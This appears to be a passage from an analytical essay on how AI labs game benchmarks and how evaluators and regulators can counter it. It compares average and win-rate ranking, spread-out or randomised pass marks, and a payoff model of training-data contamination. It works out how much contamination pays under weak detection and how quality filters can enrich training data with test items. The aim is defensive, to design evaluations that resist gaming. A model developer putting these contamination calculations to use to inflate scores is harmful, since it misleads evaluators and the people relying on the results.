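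Adding the second test helps far more than the choice of weights does. It cuts the error from 38.6 to 25.0, while hiding the separate scores reduces it by only another half a point. Hiding them also deprives readers of information they may need, such as whether a model is better at programming or at writing, and it fails if labs can run the gameable test themselves and publish their results. An official evaluator with private tests could use Ball's method more easily than the operator of a public leaderboard.

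### How to combine many tests

How scores are combined affects how many tests a lab has to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain average with the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests.

A lab that memorises one test in a set of 24 and raises its score on it from 50 to 100 adds about two points to its average, which may be enough to pass several rivals. If models are ranked by win rate instead, the lab benefits only from the number of models it overtakes on that test, not from how far it beats them.

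For each model, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the fewest datasets its developer would have to train on for it to rank first. For 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tests, the median was 13 datasets when models were ranked by average score and 22 when they were ranked by win rate. For 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, the median was 16 subjects with average score and between 44 and 45 with win rate. Ranking by median score on the 24 tests gave no protection, because training on 12 of them was then enough.

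These numbers are based on the assumptions that training on one dataset doesn't improve results on the others and that rivals do nothing. Practice with exam-style questions can raise many scores at once, so a lab may need far fewer datasets. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under a win rate, the set of datasets that takes the least effort to train on can be extremely hard to compute, but they point out that a lab may still find a good enough set easily.

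A win rate ignores how large the differences between models are, and adding a third model to the list can change the order of the other two. It may also affect what labs build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites a finding by Donahue and Raghavan that the standard win rate can encourage developers to make similar models, while some weighted versions encourage them to specialise.

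### Softening pass marks and rank rewards

Combining tests doesn't remove the incentive to game if a large reward still depends on reaching one particular total. In the earlier example, where reaching the pass mark of 70 was worth 5 points of reputation, every lab with an honest score between 60 and 70 gamed the test just enough to score exactly 70.

If the regulator instead spread the same reward evenly over scores from 60 to 80, each extra point would be worth only 0.25. Most labs in that range would inflate their scores by 2.5 points, and readers could subtract that amount. A regulator could spread the reward this way by requiring stronger safeguards as a model's results get worse, instead of imposing all of them below a single cutoff.

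Some decisions have to be yes or no, such as whether a lab may release a model. For these decisions, the regulator could draw the pass mark at random between 60 and 80 after labs have submitted their models. Each extra point in that range would raise the chance of passing by 5 percentage points, so it would again be worth 0.25. But chance would decide whether a model that scored 70 could be released, which the regulator might find hard to defend in public.

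If every lab were willing to game its score by up to ten points, raising the pass mark to 80 would let through exactly the models whose honest score is at least 70. But a lab whose model honestly scored 75 would fail if it refused to game. Frankel and Kartik cite theoretical papers in favour of random decisions and of stricter thresholds, but a stricter threshold penalises honest labs for other labs' gaming.

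Leaderboards have thresholds too. In Chen and colleagues' model, labs compete hardest for first place if only the winner gains, and for tenth place if the top ten gain equally. Rewards that fall gradually with rank weaken the incentive to overtake another lab. A leaderboard's operator doesn't control what customers and investors pay for, but can show models as tied when the difference between their scores could easily be due to chance.

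### Making contamination risky

Equal training leaves memorised answers in place, so an evaluator also needs to deter labs from training on them. The formula behind the contamination game in *Gaperon*, outlined earlier, shows what this depends on. If c is the share of benchmark data in training, from 0 to 1, a developer's payoff is

m(c − average c of the others) − ac − D × p(c) − F

Here m is the gain from a higher score, a is the loss of general ability, D is the penalty for detected contamination, and p(c) is the chance of detection when the amount of contamination is c. F is a fixed loss from any contamination. Other developers' choices affect a developer's payoff but not its best choice of c. If m is smaller than a, nobody contaminates. Otherwise, each developer adds benchmark data until the gain from adding a little more equals the increase in the expected penalty, provided the total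 gain also covers F.

Suppose m − a is 10, the penalty is 50 and F is zero. If the chance of detection is c², a developer gains most by using 10 per cent benchmark data, which carries only a 1 per cent chance of being caught. Doubling the penalty would only halve the contamination. If the chance of detection were c, the same amount would carry a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and any penalty above 10 would stop contamination altogether. Detecting small amounts of contamination therefore matters more than confirming obvious cases, but *Gaperon*'s developers know of no method that can identify mildly contaminated models with great confidence.

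The developers considered removing benchmark questions from their training data. They decided against it because they were going to compare their models with others whose makers had not removed such questions thoroughly.

A developer can also add test questions to its training data unintentionally. Labs often use automatic filters to pick out the best web pages for training. *Gaperon* mixed 35 benchmark questions and their answers into almost 100,000 web documents and had four filters rank everything by quality. One widely used filter placed all the MMLU questions and all the school maths problems in its top 5 per cent. A lab that kept only that top 5 per cent would make such questions about 20 times as common in its training data. It could truthfully say that it had only been looking for good text, so a penalty that requires proof of intent would rarely apply.
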